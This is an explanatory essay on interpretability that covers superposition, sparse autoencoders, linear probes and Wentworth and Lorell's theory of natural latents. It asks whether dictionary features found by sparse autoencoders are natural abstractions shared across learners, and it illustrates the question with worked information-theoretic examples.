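# Natural latents as targets for interpretability, and whether dictionary features are natural abstractions

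## Features, sparse autoencoders, probes and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the numbers a network computes internally. Much of this work is a search for units, which are pieces of the internal state that a person can understand one at a time, such as a piece that responds to mentions of a particular bridge. The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. It is the conjecture that a wide range of learning systems in the same environment converge on the same high-level concepts, and that these are largely the concepts humans already use. If that is true, the units researchers find in a network should match familiar concepts, and researchers working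 independently should find the same ones.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector h of n numbers, called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use, n is 768.

The simplest candidates for units are neurons, the individual entries of the vector. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to a mixture of things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In some parts of a network, the individual entries have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that one could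 apply a random invertible transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the weights that read from them, and get a model that behaves identically although every entry has changed.

So researchers turned from entries to directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

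h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, d₁ is the direction for the first concept, and f₁ is a number for how strongly that concept is present. The step from concepts to activation is linear, but the step from text to concepts need not be, since whether a passage mentions a bridge is a complicated function of the text. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". One reason to expect roughly this structure is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step.

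In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that directions are the best representation of every concept, and the weak form that they suit only some. The survey finds good support for the weak form and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. The days of the week are a well-known difficult case for the strong form. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work that found that GPT-2's activations for the weekday names form a cycle, which takes at least two dimensions to describe.

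### More concepts than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so a 768-dimensional space has at most 768. A language model plausibly has to track far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to show that this can happen. One network compressed five made-up features, of unequal importance, into two dimensions and then reconstructed them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. When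 each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Neighbouring arms of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto each of the two neighbouring directions gives a false reading of 0.31, and projecting it onto each of the two far ones gives −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset in front of it can remove the positive ones too. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, this offset also shrinks the true values. The interference is worse when several features are active at once, because their false readings add up. The arrangement is therefore useful only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Extra dimensions help a great deal because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially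 with n.

It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues illustrate one such cause with a single neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training produces a neuron that mixes A and B although nothing is in superposition. A mixed neuron is therefore only weak evidence of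 a clean set of underlying concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long, unknown list, then recovering that list from a large sample of activations is a dictionary learning problem. Researchers in signal processing and neuroscience studied this problem decades before it was applied to language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a fast, approximate way to solve it. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations in two steps.

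z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation of length n into a code z of length m, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ makes every entry of z nonnegative and most of them zero. The decoder then produces the reconstruction ĥ. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and ĥ is the sum of the few columns with nonzero entries in z, each multiplied by its entry, plus an offset. The columns together form the dictionary, and m is its size. A dictionary feature is one unit of the SAE, consisting of a column of W_dec and the encoder's rule for when that unit fires.

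Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss over a very large sample of activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on codes with too much activity, and λ sets how much reconstruction error the researcher will accept in exchange for sparsity.

In the ReLU+L1 version, σ is a ReLU and S is the L1 norm of z, which here is the sum of its entries. A count of the nonzero entries would be closer to what researchers want, but that count does not change when the weights change slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. With the L1 penalty, the SAE could shrink every entry of z and lengthen the decoder columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing its output. Researchers prevent this by holding every column at length 1, or by multiplying each entry in the penalty by the length of its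 column. The penalty still depends on a feature's strength as well as its presence, so an SAE of this kind tends to give low values even where a feature is plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage.

The TopK version, for which Leask and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024), drops the L1 term. Its σ keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. Without the L1 term, nothing shrinks the remaining entries, and the researcher sets sparsity directly by choosing k instead of tuning λ. But every token gets k features, no matter how much there is to record about it. These SAEs often need an additional loss term to bring back units that have stopped firing.

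Both versions train an SAE to reconstruct activations from only a few features at a time, and neither objective includes a term for concepts. Researchers check afterwards whether the features mean anything, usually by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three ReLU+L1 SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The strongest activations of one feature in the largest dictionary are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker activations extend to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also activates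 on images, although the SAE was trained only on text.

Templeton and colleagues chose to showcase features that were easy to interpret. They had a language model rate about a thousand activations of each and found that strong activations reliably coincided with the proposed concept. They had more difficulty measuring whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, and a label is justified only if both hold. Other features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may not represent concepts at all. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical treatment, raises the possibility that some correspond to whole propositions, or to attitudes such as goals.

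### Probes and cosine similarity

A linear probe, unlike a sparse autoencoder, starts from a property the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects inputs labeled for that property, such as true and false sentences, and trains a simple classifier that computes w · h + b from the activation h and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive. The vector w is then a candidate direction for the property. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

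Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, such as two features from different dictionaries or a dictionary feature and a probe. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.7 is far beyond chance, but the threshold for calling two directions the same feature is a choice.

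### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth developed the hypothesis in posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he noted that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all there is to know about trees, but no simple part of it would represent "tree". Neural networks trained only to predict their data often do contain such a part, either a single neuron or a direction in activation space, and this happens across a fair variety of architectures and datasets. Wentworth explained this by proposing that "tree" summarises the information about a clump of matter that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the tree's cells have no predictable effect at a distance because noise wipes it out, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict distant things will keep the summary and discard the cell-level detail.

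A year later, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he stated the idea in general form, with physics as the model case. Balls bounce without friction in a box. Their collisions are chaotic, so any small uncertainty about the starting positions soon grows until the positions are unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box survive, and those are the quantities in the ideal gas law. Wentworth expected most everyday concepts to work in much the same way, and he divided the hypothesis into three claims:

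- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. The world might allow compact summaries, but different networks might learn different ones. Networks might also learn the same summaries, but ones that humans have no word for. Elhage and colleagues mention that AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. This slightly weakens the evidence from trees, because people noticed the tree direction when they already had the concept, and they could easily have missed a direction for something unnamed.

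Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) found mixed evidence for convergence when they reviewed Wentworth's work in *Natural Abstractions*. They report that networks often develop similar circuits, and that researchers can often align one network's internal representations with another's. But they also cite a study in which small networks trained on group composition, a task from abstract algebra, learned different representations even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

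Chan, Lang and Jenner add the requirement that the shared abstractions form a roughly discrete set. For example, one system might track a rotating gear's speed v and temperature T, while another tracks only the combination av + bT, for some numbers a and b. If every choice of a and b were equally good, there would be a continuous family of summaries and no reason for two learners to arrive at the same one. Wentworth and David Lorell have since tried to pin down which summaries are privileged using natural latents. A latent variable is a variable in a model of the world that nobody observes directly, and it is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

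Activations have a close parallel to the gear example. Suppose a text involves both a cat and a car, and its activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for each concept. A dictionary can reconstruct this activation with zero squared error from those two directions or from a single direction halfway between them. Elhage and colleagues regard cat and car as features and cat+car as a mixture. But the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate directions and about 1.41 for the mixture, so SAE training would favor the mixture if cats and cars appeared together often enough.

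Between 2022 and 2024, researchers had considerable hope that larger and better dictionaries would settle such choices. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 of the same features forming reliably across models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues proposed that a "basic set" of meaningful directions might underlie the more complex ones. They stayed agnostic about whether models are made of features, but they took their results on universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features, as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. Leask and colleagues trace to the same work the conjecture that a large enough dictionary would contain the "true features". Their own 2025 paper defined this goal precisely as a canonical set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units), and argued that SAEs do not deliver one. This leaves open whether the features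 any such tool returns are concepts that any learner in the same world would share, or one of many workable ways to divide up the activations.

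## The argument that interpretable units should be natural latents

Researchers need a test of whether a concept is shared or merely convenient, and the test should not depend on how anyone extracted the concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for such a test by imagining two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models give the same probabilities for some set of observations, but each explains them with its own latent variables, which may have nothing obvious in common. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the general problem that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice would have to find in her own model to be sure, without seeing Bob's, that his model contains it too.

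Alice and Bob divide the observations into at least two parts, X₁ and X₂. These could be two runs of rolls of the same die, or two regions of a container of gas. Both agents assign the same joint probabilities to X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts, as modellers normally want. Beyond that, Bob's model can be anything.

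### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Suppose a die has an unknown bias. A run of sixes in the first hundred rolls is evidence about the bias, so it makes sixes more likely in the next hundred. The bias is a mediator because, for someone who already knows it, the first hundred rolls give no further information about the next hundred.

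Real variables rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε. They measure the error in bits, as the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the one in which the equation holds. With two observables, this is equivalent to requiring I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, where I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits X₁ still provides about X₂ once Λ is known. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* restates the theory in this form.

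A latent variable is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone is enough to work it out. In the exact case, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which a viewer can tell from any one small patch of the bike. In the approximate case, they require

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing Xᵢ. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a small entropy means that some function of Xᵢ equals Λ with high probability. For discrete variables it does, because a standard bound shows that guessing the most likely value of Λ given Xᵢ is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits.

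Each condition is easy to meet without the other. X₁ is a mediator, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. A constant is redundant, because it can be computed from either variable alone. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly does so for two well-separated regions of the gas. Either region alone gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the positions and velocities of the particles in one region carry almost no information about those in the other.

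Likewise, if part of a system's state persists over time while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the persistent part is an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one. The total energy in Wentworth's box of bouncing balls is an example.

### Why any mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′.

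In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both of these equal Λ′, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Λ′ therefore takes a single value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

With errors, the theorem becomes a bound on how much uncertainty about Λ′ remains for someone who knows Λ:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

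Here ε_med is the mediation error of Λ, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the redundancy errors of Λ′ with respect to X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* offers an algebraic alternative, and for two observables the algebra is short. First, split the uncertainty into the part that seeing X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:

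H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most ε₁, because X₁ alone nearly determines Λ′. Adding X₂ to the other term can only increase it, and the result splits again:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most ε₂, because at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain once X₂ is known. Adding the three pieces gives the bound.

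In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for a coin's bias. She flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, X₁ and X₂, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is the redundant variable. Carol can read it off the first batch with no error, but she can only infer it from the second. If the second batch has 900 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, but if the second has 505, the first is almost as likely to have had a majority of tails.

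Averaged over the possible second batches, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives about the same value. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the prior probability lies within 0.03 of one half. The median is uncertain by about one bit in that range and almost certain outside it, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

With ε_med = 0 and both redundancy errors set to 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately halves this to 0.058, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds, and even its cruder form is only about three times the calculated value.

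The median is not a natural latent. Someone who knows only that most flips were heads does not know whether the coin lands heads 51% or 95% of the time, so one batch would still help them predict the other. The example shows how a mediator contains a redundant variable, and the mediator may contain much more.

### When Alice can count on Bob

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same X₁ and X₂, the two latents therefore determine each other. If the latents are only approximately natural, each leaves a bounded amount of uncertainty about the other.

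Both agents' latent variables must mediate between X₁ and X₂. Given this, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call this guaranteed translatability.

The "if" half follows directly from the theorem, since Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" half, Bob may use any mediator, including X₁ or X₂ itself. Alice's variable is therefore guaranteed to be a function of his only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant by definition.

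The "only if" half depends on very strange Bobs, such as one whose entire theory of the die is a transcript of its first hundred rolls. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents are the only guaranteed translatable variables "absent further constraints". Neural networks are heavily constrained by their limited capacity, and most large language models also have similar architectures and learn from similar text. Such networks could share a variable that is not a natural latent over anything. Finding the same unit in two networks therefore does not establish that it is a natural latent, and a unit that fails the conditions is not necessarily peculiar to one network.

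The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable contains Alice's, and doesn't limit how much else it may contain. Alice can rule out this excess only if she knows that Bob's variable is redundant as well.

### From Bob's model to a network's activations

Wentworth and Lorell's case for interpretability puts a neural network in Bob's place. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes two tasks that people call interpretability. The first, reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit, is common, and the post classes it as conceptually easy. The second is to match things inside the network with the things outside it that they represent, preferably things that people also have concepts for. The post argues that this second task is harder and has most of the value for AI alignment. People's goals concern things like friends and trees, which are high-level variables in their models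 of the world. An AI system meant to pursue those goals needs to represent the same variables, and someone has to be able to check that it does.

A language model can produce text with nearly the same statistics as human text and still, in principle, organise the world in a completely different way, so predictive success does not show that its internal variables match ours. A simplified circuit would not show this either, since a small circuit can compute with variables that nobody recognises. The natural latent conditions are useful here because Alice can check them in her own model and use them to draw conclusions about the network's internals.

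In the example in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a sequence of numbers as rolls of one biased die. In her model, the bias approximately mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and she can estimate it reasonably well from either hundred. Bob is a large neural network with messy internals that has learned to predict the same sequence, and by assumption its predictions now match Alice's. An interpretability researcher then examines the network's activations.

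Suppose the researcher finds some activation vectors that approximately mediate between the first hundred numbers and the second hundred. The theorem implies that these vectors must approximately encode the bias, because they are a mediator and the bias is redundant. They could also encode other things, such as the exact order of the first hundred.

Now suppose the researcher finds directions along which the activations can be estimated precisely from either the first hundred numbers or the next hundred alone. These activations are redundant and the bias is the mediator, so the bias must contain nearly all the information in them. They could contain less than the bias, for example only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2, while the bias includes the rate for every face.

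If the activations along some directions pass both tests, then they and the bias encode each other. The researcher can then call them "the bias of the die" based on two statistical facts, whereas researchers usually label units based on their impression of the inputs that activate them most strongly.

None of this shows that a network will have such activations. Wentworth and Lorell offer a looser argument for that claim in *Natural Latents*. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict some observations from others through a narrow bottleneck will tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system whose conclusions must hold when individual inputs are lost or corrupted will tend to track it. The argument is close to Wentworth's 2020 explanation of why networks learn trees. Wentworth and Lorell present it as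 an intuition, and it has not been proved.

They also point to evidence that convergence already happens. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before they hear the word. For convergence between people and networks, they cite Cunningham and colleagues (2023), who used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models. For convergence between networks, they cite the success of model merging, which combines separate models into one, and work by Huh and colleagues (2024) on similar representations in different networks.

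These findings motivate the theory, so the theory gives no independent reason to trust them. A researcher who accepts natural latents partly because sparse autoencoders find interpretable features cannot cite natural latents as evidence that those features are shared. The theory and the features need separate support, which for the features means checking whether independent attempts recover the same ones.

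### Whether the premises hold for a network

Several conditions have to hold before the theorem applies to a real network.

**Agreement on the observables.** The two agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. The theorem can still apply to a network that knows far more chemistry than Alice, on a topic where their predictions match. However, it assumes that they match exactly. The theorem is robust to errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that it is not robust to disagreement between the agents' predictions.

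The counterexample there uses two strings of a million random bits each, X₁ and X₂. Alice is nearly certain that X₂ is a copy of X₁, while Bob is nearly certain that the strings are independent. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. For Alice, the whole string is a natural latent with a tiny error. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of around a billionth of a bit. The KL divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

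How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits counts as a small disagreement. The post acknowledges that the two distributions are intuitively very different and that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. As a partial repair, it describes how to construct a specific approximate natural latent for any distribution by resampling each observable from its probability given the others. In the example, the agents still disagree about how likely each value of this latent is, but they agree to within about 100 bits about what each value implies for the strings. The post calls the bound for a general version of the repair mediocre because it grows with the number of observables. A person and a language model never agree exactly, so an argument from human concepts to network internals needs a result like this, and the existing one is weak.

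Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide the observations, and the division can change whether a latent counts as natural. If each roll of the die is its own observable, the bias is not redundant, because a single roll is not enough to determine it. But either half of 1,000 rolls gives a good estimate of the bias, so it is approximately redundant when each half is treated as one observable. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations like this because their error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows.

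For a language model, there is no obvious split. Two passages from the same article share a topic, a language and an author, while two articles by the same author usually share a language but may not share a topic. A researcher has to specify the passages before testing whether "the topic" is a natural latent, because a test with the wrong passages would reject a good concept.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. In the exact case, f₁(X₁) must always equal f₂(X₂). *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* represents this as a table, with the values of X₁ along one side and X₂ along the other. The combinations that can occur must fall into blocks that share no rows or columns, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent within each block. The natural latent is the label of the block.

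A little noise destroys this pattern. In *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time an independent coin flip replaces the copy. They still share 0.955 bits out of a possible 1. But every combination of values can now occur, so the blocks merge, and the only quantity you can compute with certainty from either variable alone is a constant.

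Information theorists have had names for the two parts of this problem since the 1970s. The Gács–Körner common information is the most shared information that two observers can each extract with certainty from their own observations. Wyner's common information is the least that a variable must contain to explain all the dependence between those observations. An exact natural latent exists only when the two quantities are equal. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a tutorial, notes that for two Gaussian (bell-curve) variables that are correlated but not perfectly so, the Gács–Körner quantity is zero and Wyner's is positive. Such variables therefore have no exact natural latent.

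Approximate natural latents remain possible, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how good they can be in the Gaussian case. It defines redundancy error as the information one view adds about Λ when the other is already known, which is more lenient than the entropy condition above. Two views with a correlation of 0.8 share about 0.74 bits. A variable that explains all of their dependence has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits for each view. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits, meaning that much of the dependence is left unexplained, lowers this to about 0.26 bits. The best balance puts the mediation and redundancy errors at about 0.16 bits each. At a correlation of 0.99, these balanced errors rise only to about 0.2 bits each, while the information the views share rises to about 2.8 bits. Natural latents are therefore a good approximation only where the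 views overlap heavily.

The same post applies this to a die, using a two-sided one in its calculation. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. However long the runs are, adding Bob's would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate of the bias, giving her another half a bit of information about it. So the exact bias never becomes a good natural latent. A bias rounded to the nearest few percent does better on redundancy but leaves some of the dependence between the runs unexplained. The die argument for interpretability still holds in this rounded form, but it relies more on the word "approximately" than the informal version suggests.

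Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets the more lenient redundancy condition a stochastic natural latent. In a reader's example under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a mirror fogs up and skin gets goose pimples depending on the temperature. If both change at the same threshold, someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent but fails the entropy condition. Whether the temperature is above or below the threshold satisfies both the lenient condition and the entropy condition.

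That post claimed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, one that satisfies the stricter definition also exists, with comparable error. A step in the proof was invalid, and a note on the post now points to a new proof from about a year later. The result matters in practice because stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, by finding three variables such that each mediates between the other two.

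**Activations as mediators.** A language model that reads a passage X₁ and then predicts a passage X₂ uses X₁ only through the activations it computes from it. The full set of those activations, across all layers, therefore mediates between the passages under the model's own probabilities. This result is weak because X₁ is also a mediator. It shows only that the activations, like the text, contain the shared variable somewhere.

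Researchers usually want to attach a concept to a few directions at one layer, but these directions need not mediate between X₁ and X₂, because the model can also draw on other directions and other layers when it processes X₂. To apply the theorem, a researcher would have to show that, given the values along the chosen directions, the rest of X₁ makes almost no difference to the model's predictions about X₂. That is a demanding test for any small set of directions, and it requires much more than showing that they fire on the right inputs.

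### What the theorem leaves open

Even when every premise holds, the theorem identifies a variable only up to relabelling. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are the same natural latent, and so is temperature written in a code that assigns a different arbitrary symbol to each value. Two networks with the same natural latent could therefore store it in different ways. One might use a single direction, another a curve, and a third a pattern spread over many directions that takes a complicated calculation to decode. Conditional entropy doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much uncertainty remains and doesn't depend on how hard that uncertainty is to remove.

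So the theorem does not imply that a natural latent will be a direction in activation space, or that it will be absent from most inputs. Linearity and sparsity are separate assumptions, which sparse autoencoders build into their training objective. For example, the day of the week could well be a natural latent over two news reports written on the same day, but GPT-2 represents weekdays as a cycle, which no single direction captures.

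Relabelling also affects the example of the rotating gear with speed v and temperature T. Suppose the pair (v, T) is a natural latent over some observations of the gear. A single combination av + bT then fails to mediate, so the theorem excludes a learner that tracks only that combination. But a learner that tracks v + T and v − T has the same information as one that tracks v and T, so the two are equivalent under the theorem, which gives no reason to prefer v and T as the axes.

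A different choice of observables can separate speed from temperature. Two recordings of the gear's position at different times share information about its speed and, if heat does not affect the motion, none about its temperature. Speed alone is then the natural latent over the recordings. If natural latents single out individual concepts, they do so through many such choices of observables, each picking out its own variable.

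*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives cars, trees, rolling and orange-ness as examples of concepts that natural latents should eventually explain, but each is expected to involve several latent variables and different naturality conditions. The post mentions a simple clustering model, still under development, with two sets of variables, each natural over different observables given the other. A clustering model has to determine both which things belong together and what the members of a group have in common, and each answer depends on the other. The plan is to build structures rich enough for ordinary concepts and then extend the guarantees to those structures.

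Other researchers approach the same problem by comparing whole models. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes condensation, a theory that gives criteria for choosing among latent variable models and conditions under which two agents' models will use the same variables. Neither the Alice and Bob theorem nor the published examples yet specify which variables, or how many, a researcher should expect to find in a network for a concept like "car".

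## What the argument predicts for a dictionary feature

A sparse autoencoder produces many variables, one for each feature in its dictionary. Its training objective doesn't include mediation or redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent. The loss treats each token separately, so it doesn't compare one passage with another. The two conditions concern how parts of the world depend on each other and don't involve activations.

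The hope that dictionary features coincide with natural abstractions rests on sparsity. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for, gives the usual reasoning: a whole dataset spans many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains only a few. If so, a code that has to rebuild each activation from a few units should tend to use concepts as its units, and the paper reports that it often does.

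Sparse reconstruction cannot guarantee this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token if its directions densely covered the space, but the dictionary would have no structure worth studying.

A sparsity penalty can also discourage a dictionary from learning a natural latent. The language of a text is a good candidate for a natural latent, since any paragraph reveals it, but in a mostly English corpus a feature for English would be active almost all the time, which the penalty discourages. A feature for one punctuation mark is rarely active and so incurs little penalty, but it carries almost no information about the rest of the text.

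### Three kinds of recurrence and two conditions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem predicts nothing about dictionaries without further assumptions. One is that a network represents each natural latent along one direction, and another is that SAE training gives that direction its own unit. The theorem implies neither, but researchers need something like both to interpret dictionary features as natural abstractions.

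Under this assumption, a feature for a natural latent should reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with a different seed, because the seed sets only the starting weights and doesn't affect which variables mediate between two passages. The feature should also survive in a larger dictionary, which can represent more variables without dropping this one. Finally, it should appear in dictionaries for other networks that predict the same text well.

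The prediction about other networks is the closest to the story of Alice and Bob, since two networks with similar predictions are roughly two agents who agree on the observables. Two dictionaries for one network describe a single agent, so agreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds is evidence about that network and bears only indirectly on convergence between minds.

The remaining predictions apply to a single feature in a single dictionary. By redundancy, a researcher should be able to read the feature's value from either of two separate parts of the input. The network has to process the parts separately, because a language model's later activations can copy information from earlier tokens, so a feature that fires throughout a text may depend entirely on the opening sentence. By mediation, once the feature's value is known, the first part should not help predict the second.

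### A text in two halves

A made-up example shows how to measure these conditions for a feature. The numbers are an original calculation, not a published result.

A text has two halves and a topic with two equally likely values. Each half points to the correct topic 95% of the time, independently once the topic is known, and the halves have nothing else in common. The topic's entropy is 1 bit. Someone who reads one half still has this much uncertainty about it:

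−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

The topic mediates exactly, by construction. The halves point to the same topic with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so reading the first half reduces uncertainty about which topic the second will point to from 1 bit to 0.453 bits. The halves therefore share 0.547 bits of information, all of which the topic accounts for.

Suppose a dictionary feature fires when the first half of a text contains a percent sign. This happens in 1% of texts and has no connection with the topic or the second half.

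| | Topic | Percent sign in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 0.081 bits |
| Uncertainty after reading the first half | 0.286 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty after reading the second half | 0.286 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Dependence between the halves left unexplained | 0 bits | 0.547 bits |

The redundancy error is the larger of the two uncertainties. In bits, the percent sign's error is less than a third of the topic's, even though the second half gives no information about it. The percent sign's error is small only because there was little uncertainty about it to begin with.

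By the theorem's bound, any other exact mediator must determine the topic to within 2 × 0.286 ≈ 0.573 bits, so it must contain at least 0.427 bits of information about the topic. The bound on the remaining uncertainty for the percent sign is 0.081 bits, which is the uncertainty with no information, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another mediator contains any information about the percent sign.

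Researchers should therefore divide a feature's redundancy error by its entropy. The topic's error is 29% of its entropy and the percent sign's is 100%. The correction matters a lot for sparse autoencoders, because their features are designed to fire rarely. A feature that fires in one passage out of a thousand has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so its error would fall below almost any fixed threshold.

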